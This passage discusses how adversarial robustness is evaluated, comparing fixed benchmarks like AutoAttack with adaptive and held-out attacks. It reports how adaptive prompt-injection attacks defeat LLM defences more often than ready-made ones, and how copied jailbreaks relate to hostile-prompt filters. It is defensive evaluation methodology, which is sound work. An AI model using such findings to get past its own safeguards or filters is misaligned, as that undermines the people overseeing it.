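RobustBench averages its results for common corruptions, such as blur. Croce and colleagues explain that nobody chooses these corruptions to mislead the model, so the average case is the relevant one.

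Fixed tests can become outdated. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that AutoAttack and similar attacks severely overestimate the robustness of some newer defences, because these attacks count outcomes that are harmless to the defender as successes.

Language models show a similar difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that on the model Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the best attack, averaged over the defences, was 21.7% with ready-made injections and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The ranking of defences can change too. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), a separate attacker learned by trial and error to defeat each defended model. On GPT-OSS-20B, the defence that had done better against fixed attacks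 let through 57.4% of the adaptive ones, while the other let through 37.0%. A designer using a rotation over fixed attacks could have chosen the wrong defence.

### What held-out tests add

A strong test can still use attacks similar to those a model was trained on. RobustBench has no entry rules about training attacks. When Croce and colleagues described the leaderboard in 2021, its best entries used variants of adversarial training with PGD, and two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of PGD. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model resists strong attacks under one threat model, but not that it resists unfamiliar kinds of attack. Croce and colleagues suggest that a future leaderboard could cover attacks unseen in training.

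Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn against testing a defence only on attacks used in its training, because it may have overfitted to them. Holding an attack out shows how much of the defence's score depends on training on that attack.

The clearest example is the XGBoost detector in the intrusion study, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. The detector was proved robust to altered versions of known attacks, and a proof is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack. Yet on average it caught fewer than half of the attacks in a held-out family. Zaro therefore wants researchers to report robustness and held-out detection separately, and to stop citing robustness as evidence that a detector can catch new attacks.

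Results on familiar data can mislead in the same way outside security. Andrews and colleagues used a random forest and prospect theory, a standard account of how people judge risks, to predict how much a gamble is worth to someone. When both were trained and tested on the same group of people, the forest was slightly better for most groups. On new groups, both could come within 2% of the lowest achievable error, but at the 95th percentile the forest's error was 6.42 times that minimum, compared with 2.62 times for prospect theory.

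In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin calls held-out and adaptive tests complementary. Holding out datasets tests how well a classifier performs on unfamiliar data, while adaptive attacks test it against someone trying to defeat it.

An adaptive attack is also an unseen one, because someone designs it after studying the finished defence, so the distinction between the two is not perfectly sharp. But the result of an adaptive evaluation depends on the evaluator's skill and patience, so a defence may survive only because nobody tried hard enough. Holding out each attack on a fixed list in turn is a less demanding test, but other researchers can repeat it exactly and compare their defences on equal terms.

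Held-out scores are most informative when they are low. A low score shows that an existing attack, without adaptation, can get past a defence trained on all the others. The final defence will normally be trained on that attack too, so the score is mainly a warning about new attacks. A high score is harder to interpret, since the defence may have generalised well, or the attack may have been faulty or too similar to those in training.

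### Matching the test to the attacker

Whether a held-out score or an adaptive test matters more depends on how much attackers can learn about the defence and how often they can try. If they have a copy of the model, or can send it as many inputs as they like, they can search for the worst case themselves. An average over held-out attacks is then a poor measure of the damage they could do, so adaptive testing should come first.

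Some attackers cannot try every attack. Goodfellow mentions those whose accounts a service would ban for trying one attack after another, those who do not know the image in advance, and those who have too little time. For these attackers, $R_{\text{worst}}$ may be too pessimistic, and the lowest single score is a better estimate. A ban offers little protection, however, against someone who has a copy of the model and can run all the attempts in private.

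The average matters most when attackers do not have a particular defence in mind. Someone who scans thousands of networks for weak passwords, or copies a jailbreak from a forum, uses the same method on every target. The operator of a detector then wants to know how much of a new attack family it would catch, and testing on altered versions of known attacks cannot answer that. Equal weights are rarely the right ones, though. If $w_k$ is the expected share of attacks that resemble family $k$, a better forecast is

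$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, R(\theta_{-k}, A_k), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1 .$$

Nobody knows these shares in advance, which is another reason to publish the score for each family, so that operators can apply their own weights. They could also weight each family by the harm it would cause.

Many systems face both kinds of attacker. A filter for hostile prompts may receive thousands of copied jailbreaks for every person who studies the filter. Good held-out scores are a reason to expect the filter to catch many of the copies, even when the jailbreak is new, but not to expect it to stop the person who studies it.
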